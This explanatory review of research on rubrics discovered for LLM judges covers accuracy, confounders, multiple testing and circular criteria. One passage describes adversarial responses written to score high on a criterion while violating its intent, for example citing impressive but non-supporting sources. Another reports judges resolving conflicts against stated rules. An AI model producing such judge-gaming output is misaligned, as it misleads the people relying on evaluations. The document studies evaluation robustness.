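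Roy and colleagues gave the methods 1,000 pairs from each of four datasets for discovery and kept another 3,000 for testing. HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and the expert subset of Chatbot Arena record human choices. The labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so accuracy there measures agreement with another model judge. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B each applied every rubric under two prompts, giving a verdict immediately under one and scoring each criterion first under the other. The judge's verdict was the majority of five attempts.

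In the audit, Roy and colleagues also check whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it describes a single behavior, and whether judges apply it consistently. They then use three measures to describe how a rubric relates to the data.

Applicability is the average share of a rubric's criteria that apply to a prompt. It is the same as the criteria's average coverage, except that a model decides whether a criterion applies from the prompt alone. Specificity is a rubric's applicability on its own dataset minus its applicability on another, so generic criteria score around zero.

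Effective dimensionality estimates how many different things the criteria measure. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which show how much the scores vary in each independent direction:

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ

If the scores on four criteria vary equally and independently, the result is 4. If one direction accounts for 85% of the variation and the other three for 5% each, the result is 1.8.

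To test robustness, a model writes 500 responses per criterion that are meant to score high while violating the criterion's intent. For a criterion that rewards evidence, a response might cite impressive sources that don't support the claim. A response counts as a successful attack if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirms the violation. That second model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 33 of 42 examples, so the success rates are approximate.

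The table shows accuracy averaged over all datasets, judges and prompts, but applicability and effective dimensionality for UltraFeedback only. PReMISE appears twice because Roy and colleagues later removed criteria that didn't favor the chosen responses.

| Source | Average number of criteria | Held-out accuracy | Applicability | Effective dimensionality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
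| Inverse constitutional AI | 2.8 | 67.5% | 63% | 4 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 68.7% | 3% | 10 | 30% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 68.2% | 40% | 18 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 68.1% | 75% | 7 | 44% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 68.2% | 82% | 3 | 33% |
| PReMISE, before selection | 20 | 65.0% | 58% | 15 | 46% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 20 | 68.6% | 34% | 11 | 43% |

No source leads on every measure. AgentEval's criteria apply to the most prompts and produce the most agreement between judges, but the criteria measure only about three different things. They also apply slightly less often to UltraFeedback than to the comparison dataset, so they capture nothing distinctive about UltraFeedback. AutoRule's criteria measure about 18 different things, but fewer than half apply to a typical prompt, and half of the attacks on them succeed.

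### Judges do as well without a rubric

The rubrics differ greatly, yet the judges' accuracy is between 67.5% and 68.7% with all but one of them. The choice of rubric may make little difference, since a baseline in the appendix to *PReMISE* shows that the judges are about as accurate without one. DeepSeek-V3 often gave no usable answer when it had no rubric and had to score criteria first, so excluding that case leaves five combinations of judge and prompt to compare. Across these five, accuracy averages 68.7% both without a rubric and with Auto-Rubric, and it is lower with every other source. On the three human datasets alone, Auto-Rubric adds 0.3 points and the other sources add essentially nothing.

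A judge is as accurate with AgentEval's rubric as with AutoRule's, even though AgentEval had no access to the choices. A judge's accuracy with a rubric is therefore weak evidence that the discovery method learned anything from the choices, let alone that its criteria explain them.

The gains Xie and colleagues report don't necessarily contradict this. They tested whether judges pick the response that a benchmark labels as better, and a rubric may help a judge check facts or instructions more carefully without making it agree with raters more often.

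An average close to the no-rubric baseline could also mean that the rubrics corrected many disagreements but introduced as many new ones. Counting the two separately would require repeated verdicts on each pair, because a judge's verdict can vary under the same rubric. In one check on UltraFeedback, Roy and colleagues sampled a judge repeatedly with the same rubric, and about 60% of the pairs it had got wrong came out right.

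### Common criteria can point the wrong way

Judges are less accurate with PReMISE's original rubric than with no rubric. The method favors criteria that often distinguish two responses, even if raters don't prefer the response that scores higher. For example, one response might be briefer in most pairs, but raters might choose the briefer one only half the time. A judge with "be brief" in its rubric will still reward brevity. Roy and colleagues fixed this by keeping only criteria on which the chosen response scored higher in a large enough share of the discovery pairs, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

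Most of that gain comes from UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose by more than ten points, compared with 1.4 points on the human datasets. The original criteria contained useful information about UltraFeedback. Roy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the labels from DeepSeek-V3's scores on each criterion, and it was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% when DeepSeek-V3 read the same rubric and gave an immediate verdict. A regression can give a criterion a negative weight, whereas a judge treats every criterion as something to reward. After the selection step, both methods were right 82.7% of the time.

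### Why the other scores need care

Auto-Rubric's applicability of 3% may reflect the version that Roy and colleagues tested. Most of the criteria they list for UltraFeedback each concern a single prompt, such as converting pounds to ounces or solving a cipher. Selecting criteria by coding rate would tend to keep these because they are unlike the others. The list doesn't include the five general headings that Xie and colleagues add at the end. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, each heading favored one response over the other in 72% to 98% of held-out pairs, with a criterion accuracy of 59% to 68%.

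Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria each apply to 3% of prompts on average, so fewer than one applies to the average prompt. The rubric therefore gives a judge little guidance, which may be why a judge with it is no more or less accurate than a judge without one. The low applicability may also explain why attacks on Auto-Rubric rarely succeed. Roy and colleagues point out that an attacker has little to exploit when a criterion hardly ever applies.

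Inverse constitutional AI had only two to four criteria per dataset, while Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and PReMISE had about 20 or more. Effective dimensionality can't exceed the number of criteria, so inverse constitutional AI's score of 4 on UltraFeedback was the highest it could get. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many criteria the method can find, and Movva and colleagues got ten per dataset from it.

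The ranking also depends on how the datasets are weighted. CritiQ has the best overall result on the regression test, at 69.5%, but this average gives more weight to datasets where a method produced more criteria. CritiQ produced only one criterion on HH-RLHF, so its worst result, 53.9%, counts for just 1/23 of its average. If all four datasets count equally, CritiQ drops to 65.5% and PReMISE after selection comes first with 68.5%.

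### Criteria written by people

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that judges can use rubrics, so an inability to use them may not be why rubrics add so little. The benchmark contains 1,147 difficult pairs, including many where the rejected response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Because these rubrics don't come from anyone's choices between responses, the benchmark tests whether good criteria help a judge, not whether discovery methods can find them.

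The table shows the accuracy of four of the seven judges compared. For the model-written rubrics, the judge wrote its own criteria from the prompt.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven judges, human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by 22 to 28 points. Stronger judges didn't consistently have a smaller gap, though newer models have since replaced all seven. Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full model-written rubric.

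The models' criteria mostly differed from the experts'. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics included 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. In one example, a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to ask for the missing information. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%.

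The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that mislead judges, which left more errors for a rubric to correct. Their rubrics also have an advantage over discovered ones because the experts wrote a new one for each prompt. A reusable criterion such as "helpfulness" doesn't help a judge notice that an interest rate is missing. More specific criteria can do better and still be reusable. On HH-RLHF, for example, PReMISE found the criterion that a response should ask for clarification when the user's intent or key terms are ambiguous.

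## Does a list of criteria determine the verdict?

The discovery methods described so far produce a list of criteria. The list determines the verdict on a pair when every criterion that applies favors the same response. When criteria conflict, the executor has to decide which takes priority, because the list contains no rule for that.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, and all of them apply to the hot dog pair.

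| Criterion | Criterion accuracy | Response it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the response that considers more than one view | 70% | The hedge |
| Prefer the response that answers directly | 60% | The plain yes |
| Prefer the shorter response | 60% | The plain yes |

Majority vote counts the criteria and picks the plain yes, two to one. Priority vote follows the most accurate criterion that applies, so it picks the hedge. Neither rule is clearly better here. If the criteria make independent mistakes and both responses were equally likely to win beforehand, the odds for the hedge are 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.112 to 0.108. In the original example, the rater chose the plain yes and the judge chose the hedge, but they could both have been using this same rubric.

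Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles conflict. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. For every two principles, they counted how often an annotator, human or model, sided with one over the other when the two conflicted. They then used the counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings use match results to rank players. The rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed substantially from those of the human raters.

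Such a list can leave the verdict open even when its principles don't conflict. On HH-RLHF, when at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, raters still chose the other 28.9% of the time. The raters may have cared about something else or made mistakes, or GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles.

### The same criteria with different executors

Clifford and colleagues separate the annotator model and the executor from a third role, the discoverer, which proposes the criteria. Coverage and criterion accuracy depend on the annotator model's votes, while reconstruction accuracy also depends on the executor. They measure the executor's effect with inter-executor agreement, the share of held-out pairs on which two executors with the same criteria choose the same response.

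Their six-model test of inverse constitutional AI, mentioned earlier, used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they selected 30 criteria and compared five executors. One was a model judge that read the criteria and the two responses. The other four were majority vote, priority vote, a decision tree, and LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small trees. These four used only the annotator model's votes. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations. The "refined" criteria come from ICAI+, a revised method described below.

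| Executor | Reconstruction accuracy, original criteria | Agreement with model judge, original criteria | Reconstruction accuracy, refined criteria | Agreement with model judge, refined criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 73.4% | 64.6% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 71.0% | 62.5% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 76.5% |
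| Decision tree | 58.0% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

With the original criteria, the model judge and majority vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them matches the rater on each of those pairs, so the accuracy figures imply that the judge alone is right on 15.2% of all pairs and majority vote alone on 11.4%. The judge is therefore right in only 57% of the disagreements.

Some of the judge's advantage comes from how Clifford and colleagues selected the criteria. They added criteria one at a time to maximize the accuracy of majority vote on the training pairs, and that accuracy fell from 69.5% on those pairs to 60.7% on held-out ones. In an appendix, they instead ranked the criteria by correct minus incorrect votes, as the original method does, and the judge's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

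The judge's own accuracy fell by only two points between training and held-out pairs, as one would expect if it relied mostly on its own standards and little on criteria fitted to the training data. This also fits *PReMISE*'s finding that judges do about as well without a rubric. Clifford and colleagues similarly conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge's unwritten policy, not from the list.

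### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

A person can follow the branches of a decision tree to see how the criteria combine, but the single trees did worse than majority vote. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree tests one criterion at a time and keeps no running total, so it can count votes only by having a separate branch for each combination of answers.

Suppose 29 criteria all apply to a pair. The tree can't safely stop with response A as the winner until 15 criteria have favored it, because until then the remaining votes could reverse the result. At most 14 votes are then unknown, so each endpoint where A wins covers at most 2¹⁴ combinations of votes. A wins in 2²⁸ combinations, so the tree needs at least 2²⁸ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endpoints for A's wins alone. In general, a majority vote over an odd number d of criteria needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints.

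A decision tree needs only 2d + 1 endpoints to represent priority vote over d criteria, or 59 for 29 criteria. The tree checks the most important criterion first, stops if it applies, and otherwise moves on to the next. Small trees should therefore resemble priority vote, and with the refined criteria, the decision tree and priority vote do agree on 95.5% of pairs.

The proof covers only exact majority vote, so a small tree could still come close to it on real data. This is especially plausible for the original criteria because each applies to about 17% of held-out pairs on average, so only about five of the 30 would vote on a typical pair.

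### Rewriting criteria from their mistakes

ICAI+ changes only how the method finds criteria. It tests each proposed criterion on a sample of up to 100 training pairs and stops early if the criterion looks poor. In most runs, it discards a criterion that applies to fewer than 2% of the first 50 or so pairs. It also discards one whose accuracy is below 55% after five or more votes. This saves model calls but loses some good criteria, since one that is right 65% of the time would have about a 24% chance of failing on its first five votes.

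If a criterion's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ collects examples of the criterion's correct and incorrect verdicts. A language model rewrites the criterion to fix the errors without changing the correct verdicts, and the new version goes back into the pool for testing. This continues until 50 criteria have passed.

The rewritten criteria often contain exceptions. One criterion requires concrete examples "unless the request is hypothetical, imaginative, or emphasizes simplicity". An exception like this puts part of the missing trade-off into the criterion, so the executor has less to decide.

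Averaged over the published results, coverage on held-out pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, and criterion accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%. Majority vote gained 3.9 points and nearly matched the model judge. Rewriting the criteria seems to have contributed to that gain, because majority vote did better with ten rewritten criteria than with ten that had only passed the filter. The model judge gained only one point, well within the margin of error, and still disagreed with majority vote on 21.6% of pairs.

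Higher coverage can also come from vaguer criteria. Another refined criterion calls for accurate and complete information, "avoiding both unnecessary wordiness and insufficient detail". It applies to almost any pair, but the annotator model, instead of the executor, now has to decide how to balance detail against brevity.

### The same words, read by different models

Clifford and colleagues also tested whether models interpret a criterion the same way. They took ten criteria from each of the six discoverers and had all six models vote using each criterion. Coverage agreement is how often two models agree on whether a criterion applies. Vote agreement is how often they favor the same response when both think it applies.

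| Comparison | Coverage agreement | Vote agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, original criteria | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, refined criteria | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Same model, repeated | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for the original criteria, but its detailed tables give that figure for the refined ones. Either way, rewriting the criteria barely changed vote agreement.

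In repeated runs, the average model contradicts its own earlier vote 19.5% of the time, so inconsistency alone could account for about 70% of the disagreement between models. Much of the rest comes from one weak model, GPT-5.4-nano. Comparisons that involve it average 66% vote agreement on the original criteria, compared with 75% for the others. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agree with one another 78% to 80% of the time, almost as often as the average model agrees with itself.

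Newer models still disagree about whether an output meets a criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each made 2,793 such judgments on the output of three AI research systems. They agreed on 78.5%, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was lowest for the strongest system, at 0.40, compared with 0.65 for the weakest.

Ambiguous wording is one reason the same criteria can lead to different verdicts. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm, or also harm to someone's feelings or reputation. Borrowing from law, they revise unclear rules and prescribe how to interpret them. Both remedies made a panel of models more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. But models that agree on what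 a rule means may still read it differently from the raters whose choices it describes.

The criteria also depend on which model discovers them. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced criteria about understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's criteria favored practical advice and inviting the user to say more. When each model judged by its own list, reconstruction accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.7% and 66.0%.

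### Judges that fill in missing trade-offs

Many rubrics give no weights, and judges that score criteria separately usually count them equally, as *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes. Equal weighting is itself a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, and if every criterion is worth one point, it gives the same result as a majority vote.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, propose a test of whether a rubric supports a verdict at all. Let xₖ be +1 if criterion k favors response A, −1 if it favors response B and 0 if it favors neither. With weights wₖ that add up to 1, A's lead is

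w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

A rubric supports a verdict only if every set of weights it allows gives the same winner. In the hot dog example, let v be the weight on considering more than one view. The plain yes leads by (1 − v) − v = 1 − 2v, so it wins if v is below one half and loses if v is above one half. If the rubric capped every weight at 40%, the plain yes would win, but without weights either answer could win. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the trade-off it used.

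Researchers tested how often model judges name a winner when criteria conflict, meaning that each response is better on at least one. They generated simple tasks, such as asking which of two numbers is larger, with responses that a program could check against five criteria. In the first experiment, the judges saw only which response won on each criterion. The prompt told them to pick a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and it prohibited weights and majority voting. Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model.

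Many of those choices depended on which response came first. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same response in both orders, it always picked the one that won on more criteria, following the majority rule that the prompt prohibited.

Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a similar test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in two of 9,720 judgments. But the ability to follow a stated rule doesn't help when the rubric has none. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol the full responses from 200 conflicting pairs, in both orders. When the prompt stated the rule, the model never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, the model named one in 176 of 400 cases, although it could have answered that the rubric didn't determine a winner. In 119 of those 176 cases (29.8% of all 400), it didn't explain how it had resolved the conflict.

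Again, the verdicts followed the number of criteria on each side. The model named a winner in 5% of cases where the responses won one criterion each, 66% of two-to-one cases and 96% of four-to-one cases. When it named a winner in an uneven case, it always picked the response that had won more criteria. Counting is a reasonable default, but someone who reads only the rubric and the verdict can't tell that the judge used it. The problem may also be smaller on ordinary requests, since GPT-6.1-sol stated its trade-off in 29 of the 36 conflicts it resolved on MultiPref.

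Older judges may have weighted criteria much less equally. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, without telling them how to weight these criteria. Across the evaluated models, the overall score correlated with style at 0.999 and with conciseness at 0.11. This doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts, because a judge that has decided a response is better might then rate its style more highly.

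Better weights may not make judges more accurate. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judgments on each criterion fixed and found no consistent improvement from changing how they were weighted and combined. But equally accurate ways of combining them can still give different verdicts on particular pairs, as the model judge and majority vote do on a fifth of pairs with the refined criteria.

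### Sharing the criteria and still disagreeing

A judge and a rater who use the same criteria can disagree because they weight the criteria differently or see the responses differently. MultiPref helps separate these causes because its four raters per pair scored the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference.

Pan and colleagues tried to predict each rater's overall preference from these scores, without using a model. They predicted a winner only when one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the weights given to the criteria couldn't affect the result. They made 2,707 predictions from a rater's own scores, then repeated them with the average scores of the other three raters. The predictions contradicted the rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases with the rater's own scores and in 28.8% with the other raters'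 scores. The gap was almost the same when they used one other rater's scores instead of the average, so averaging didn't cause it.

The gap shows that people can apply the same three criteria to the same pair and disagree about which response meets them. But it may overstate how much their perceptions differ. Raters who already had a favorite may have scored it higher on every criterion, which would make their own scores unusually good predictors of their verdicts.

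People also seem to resolve most conflicts in a similar way. In HUMAINE, another dataset, raters compared responses on four qualities and picked an overall winner. The table shows how often they picked the response that led on fewer qualities. The last row is calculated from the published totals.

| Rater's own scores on the four qualities | Comparisons with an overall winner | Chose the other response |
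|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three qualities against one | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Even in two-to-one conflicts, a simple count predicts the overall choice 87% of the time. This suggests that whose scores one uses matters more than how one combines them, although the same caution about raters with a favorite applies.

Raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree about the overall winner. In 23 MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed about which response was better on each criterion, but some criteria favored one response and some the other. On seven of these pairs, the raters chose different overall winners. On four of the seven, the opposing raters had given exactly the same scores, including how strongly they preferred each response. They must have weighted the criteria differently, considered something else or chosen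 inconsistently. Raters never split this way on the 50 pairs where they agreed on every criterion and the criteria didn't conflict.

The same 23 pairs also show that a model judge can assess the criteria differently from the raters. Pan and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-sol to score the three criteria itself and to name a winner only if they didn't conflict. It named one in 16 of 45 valid attempts, even though all four raters had seen a conflict. It still followed the rule every time, because its own scores showed no conflict in those 16 attempts.

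A researcher who wants to explain a disagreement should therefore collect the judge's and the rater's scores on each criterion, as well as their verdicts. In the hot dog example, both might score the plain yes as more direct and the hedge as more balanced, but the judge might give balance more weight than the rater does. Or the judge might score "it depends on individual beliefs" as a direct answer, while the rater thinks it avoids the question. Changing the weights would help resolve the disagreement only in the first case.

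## How can a criterion predict the judgments and still be the wrong explanation?

A criterion can predict choices, even on new pairs, without having influenced any of them. This can happen in several ways. Testing on held-out data is the most common safeguard, but it protects only against a criterion that fits the original data by chance.

### Confounders

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has one response with bullet points and one without, and the bulleted response is longer in 800 pairs. Raters ignore the bullets and choose the longer response 70% of the time.

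| | Pairs | Raters chose bullets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted response is longer | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Bulleted response is shorter | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |

The criterion "prefer the response with bullet points" predicts 62% of the choices, although bullets affected none of them. Length is a confounder because it is the real reason for the choices and is correlated with bullet points. New pairs from the same source would have the same correlation, so the criterion would again be about 62% accurate, and testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

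Comparing pairs matched on length can separate the effect of bullets from the effect of length. When both responses are about equally long, these raters have no length difference to react to, so they choose the bulleted response half the time. If too few pairs match that closely, the simple average of the two shares in the table can be used instead. Length helps the bulleted response in the first row and hurts it equally in the second, so averaging 70% and 30% cancels the effect of length and gives 50%. If the shares had been 75% and 40%, the average would be about 58%, and the raters would have some preference for bullets apart from length. Including a length term in a regression also controls for length.

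Controlling for length can also hide a real effect. If raters want thorough answers, and thorough answers need more words, then responses of equal length will differ less in thoroughness, and the criterion will look weaker than it is. The raters' choices alone can't show whether length is a rival explanation or a consequence of the criterion, so the researcher has to decide.

Matching also works only for features that someone measured. Suppose the raters actually respond to a hidden feature, and the criterion has no effect of its own. If both apply to every pair, then

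2a − 1 = (2q − 1)(2r − 1)

Here a is the criterion's accuracy, q is the share of pairs in which the criterion and the hidden feature favor the same response, and r is how often raters choose the response the hidden feature favors. In the bullet example, q is 80% and r is 70%, so the right side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a is 62%.

Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.24. A hidden feature can therefore fully explain the 62% accuracy only if it agrees with the bullet criterion in at least 62% of pairs and also predicts at least 62% of the choices. This rules out weak confounders, but many discovered criteria are less than 62% accurate. The criterion about overly long responses was only 57.1% accurate on Chatbot Arena. A hidden feature that agreed with it in 69% of pairs and predicted 69% of choices would fully explain that result.

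### Chance

A search through many candidate criteria will find some that fit the judgments by luck. In their search for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates from 1,000 pairs. Their default filter would keep any criterion that applies to at least 10% of the pairs, which is 100 here.

Suppose all 400 candidate criteria are unrelated to the judgments and each applies to exactly 100 pairs. Each criterion then has a 50% chance of favoring the chosen response in any given pair, and a 2.8% chance of favoring it at least 60 times. About 11 of the 400 will reach 60% accuracy, and there is a 50% chance that the best will reach 65%. A language model wrote each criterion to explain a real choice, so all 11 will probably sound reasonable.

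On 100 new pairs, the average accuracy of those 11 should fall to about 50%, and probably none will reach 60% again. But a criterion that really is 60% accurate would also score below 60% on such a test 46% of the time, so a test this small discards good criteria along with bad ones. If each candidate applied to 400 pairs instead of 100, the expected number of worthless ones reaching 60% would fall from 11 to about 0.02.

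In one run by Clifford and colleagues, the 30 selected criteria averaged 88.0% accuracy on the training pairs but 59.4% on held-out pairs. The median criterion applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). A more thorough search can increase the overfitting. Choosing criteria one at a time to maximize the accuracy of a majority vote beat a simple ranking by 3.7 points on the training pairs but did no better on held-out pairs.

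A researcher can also demand stronger evidence when testing more candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 400 candidates, a criterion would need at least 69 correct votes out of 100. This keeps the chance of accepting even one worthless criterion below 5%, but a criterion whose true accuracy is 60% would pass only about 4% of the time.

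The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share, for example to 5%. It ranks the candidates from lowest to highest p-value, the probability that a worthless criterion would do at least as well. It then accepts the first k candidates, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 400. Ten criteria with 66 correct votes each would pass together, although none would pass Bonferroni.

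In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to study flawed rubrics. They inserted eight kinds of defects into rubrics written by experts and measured how each affected 17 quality scores. Chance alone would make about seven of these 136 tests significant at the 5% level. After the correction, 46 were significant.

Any correction has to count every candidate criterion, including those from earlier runs that the researcher abandoned. If that number is unclear, the researcher can randomly reassign which response in each pair counts as chosen and rerun the whole search. The accuracy on the scrambled data shows how accurate the method can appear when the labels contain no real pattern.

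### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even with plenty of data, two criteria may be hard to tell apart. Suppose "answers directly" and "sounds confident" favor the same response in 180 of 200 pairs. Raters care only about directness, and they choose the more direct response 70% of the time. Directness will correctly predict their choice in about 140 pairs, and confidence in about 132.

That difference comes entirely from the 20 pairs where the criteria conflict. Directness predicts the raters' choice in 14 of them and confidence in 6. If raters had no preference between the two criteria, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. Collecting more pairs of the same kind helps slowly, because the criteria conflict in only one in ten. It is more efficient to find or write pairs in which the direct answer is hesitant and the confident one is evasive.

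Findeis and colleagues write that "we do not show causality" and that when one rubric performs well, others usually would too. They compare this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for when quite different models fit the same data equally well. So the choices may contain a harmful bias even if the rubric has no harmful criteria, because the method may have found a different rubric that fits just as well. They also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group's choices supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a rubric.

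Findeis and colleagues point out that a criterion can be worth knowing about even if nobody used it, because a reward model trained on the choices could still learn to follow it.

The two PRISM rubrics described earlier, which seem to be rival explanations, come from runs that Clifford and colleagues picked because their accuracies nearly matched, so they don't show how common the problem is. The rubrics may have matched in accuracy partly because neither had much influence on the verdicts. Some of the criteria, such as "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures", can apply to very few pairs, and a model judge recovers many choices without any rubric.

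One remedy is to repeat the discovery with several models and keep the criteria that recur. This removes criteria that a single run produced by chance, but models that share biases may keep proposing the same wrong explanation.

### Criteria that let a model repeat itself

Suppose a researcher tests whether the criterion "prefer the response of higher quality" explains a model judge's choices. The annotator model will pick whichever response it rates higher. If the annotator and the judge are the same model, the test in effect repeats the judge's evaluation.

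If the two sets of answers match on 80% of 200 pairs, the criterion gets 160 correct votes and 40 incorrect ones, for a score of 120. In the earlier example, "answers the question directly" scored 26. The vague criterion would top the ranking, but it gives no information about what the judge considers good.

Circularity can also affect explanations of human choices. Suppose the raters choose longer responses, and the annotator model tends to rate longer responses as more helpful. The criterion "Prefer the more helpful response" will then predict the raters' choices, even if helpfulness did not influence them. The model that proposes criteria may share this bias, which would make it more likely to suggest helpfulness.

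Vague criteria leave a lot of room for such biases. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it might reward a well-written answer that tells a customer they have 60 days to return electronics, when the store allows only 30. Longer criteria can be just as vague. One refined criterion from Clifford and colleagues favors accurate instructions that the user can act on, but puts accuracy first when the main concern is whether the instructions are correct, so it favors accuracy in both cases.

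The easiest check is to use a different annotator model. Aich and colleagues took a similar precaution, using GPT-5.5 to score rubrics and a Claude Sonnet model to insert the defects. If a criterion's accuracy falls sharply when a model from another developer applies it, the original result depended on how the first model interpreted the criterion. If the accuracy stays about the same, the two models may still share a bias. For example, all 21 models in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues leaned the same way on questions of values.

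Human labels are a stronger check. People who don't know which response was chosen can mark which response in each of a sample of pairs better fits the criterion. Suppose "more helpful" predicts 65% of the choices when the model applies it and 52% when people do. Most of its apparent success then comes from the model's idea of helpfulness, which differs from people's.

Checking that the model's votes are consistent with each other cannot replace these labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Yet the judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from the answers. Comparing its verdicts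 with the correct ones revealed this leniency and showed that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

A third check is to add placebo criteria, which show how well a criterion can score without being a real explanation. Aich and colleagues did something similar to test whether rubrics were relevant to their tasks. They scored each rubric's criteria alongside generic statements about quality and criteria from neighboring or unrelated fields. A good rubric's own criteria should clearly outscore the others.

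A discovered rubric could be tested with two placebo criteria, an irrelevant one, such as a preference for cats over dogs, and a generic one, such as "is of higher quality". If the irrelevant criterion predicts choices well, the annotator model may be picking the response it rates higher overall whenever it can't tell which response fits the criterion. The generic criterion serves as a baseline, and a specific criterion should still improve the predictions of a regression that includes it. This test is demanding because a real reason, such as directness, may already be part of the annotator's quality judgment and so may add little.

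### Predicting the verdict without the response

The wording of a criterion may predict the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on HealthBench, where doctors wrote criteria for answers to medical conversations. A small model judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether answers from four models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

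On held-out criteria, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "met" verdicts and the accuracy on "not met" verdicts. Always guessing the more common verdict would be right 78% to 89% of the time on the main dataset, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers might advise seeing a doctor while few give the correct starting dose of a drug, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone. "Not met" verdicts were also more common for criteria containing words such as "fails" and "not", but HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults, which a good answer shouldn't meet. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty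 could explain the association, and ran separate experiments that changed the answers and the criteria.

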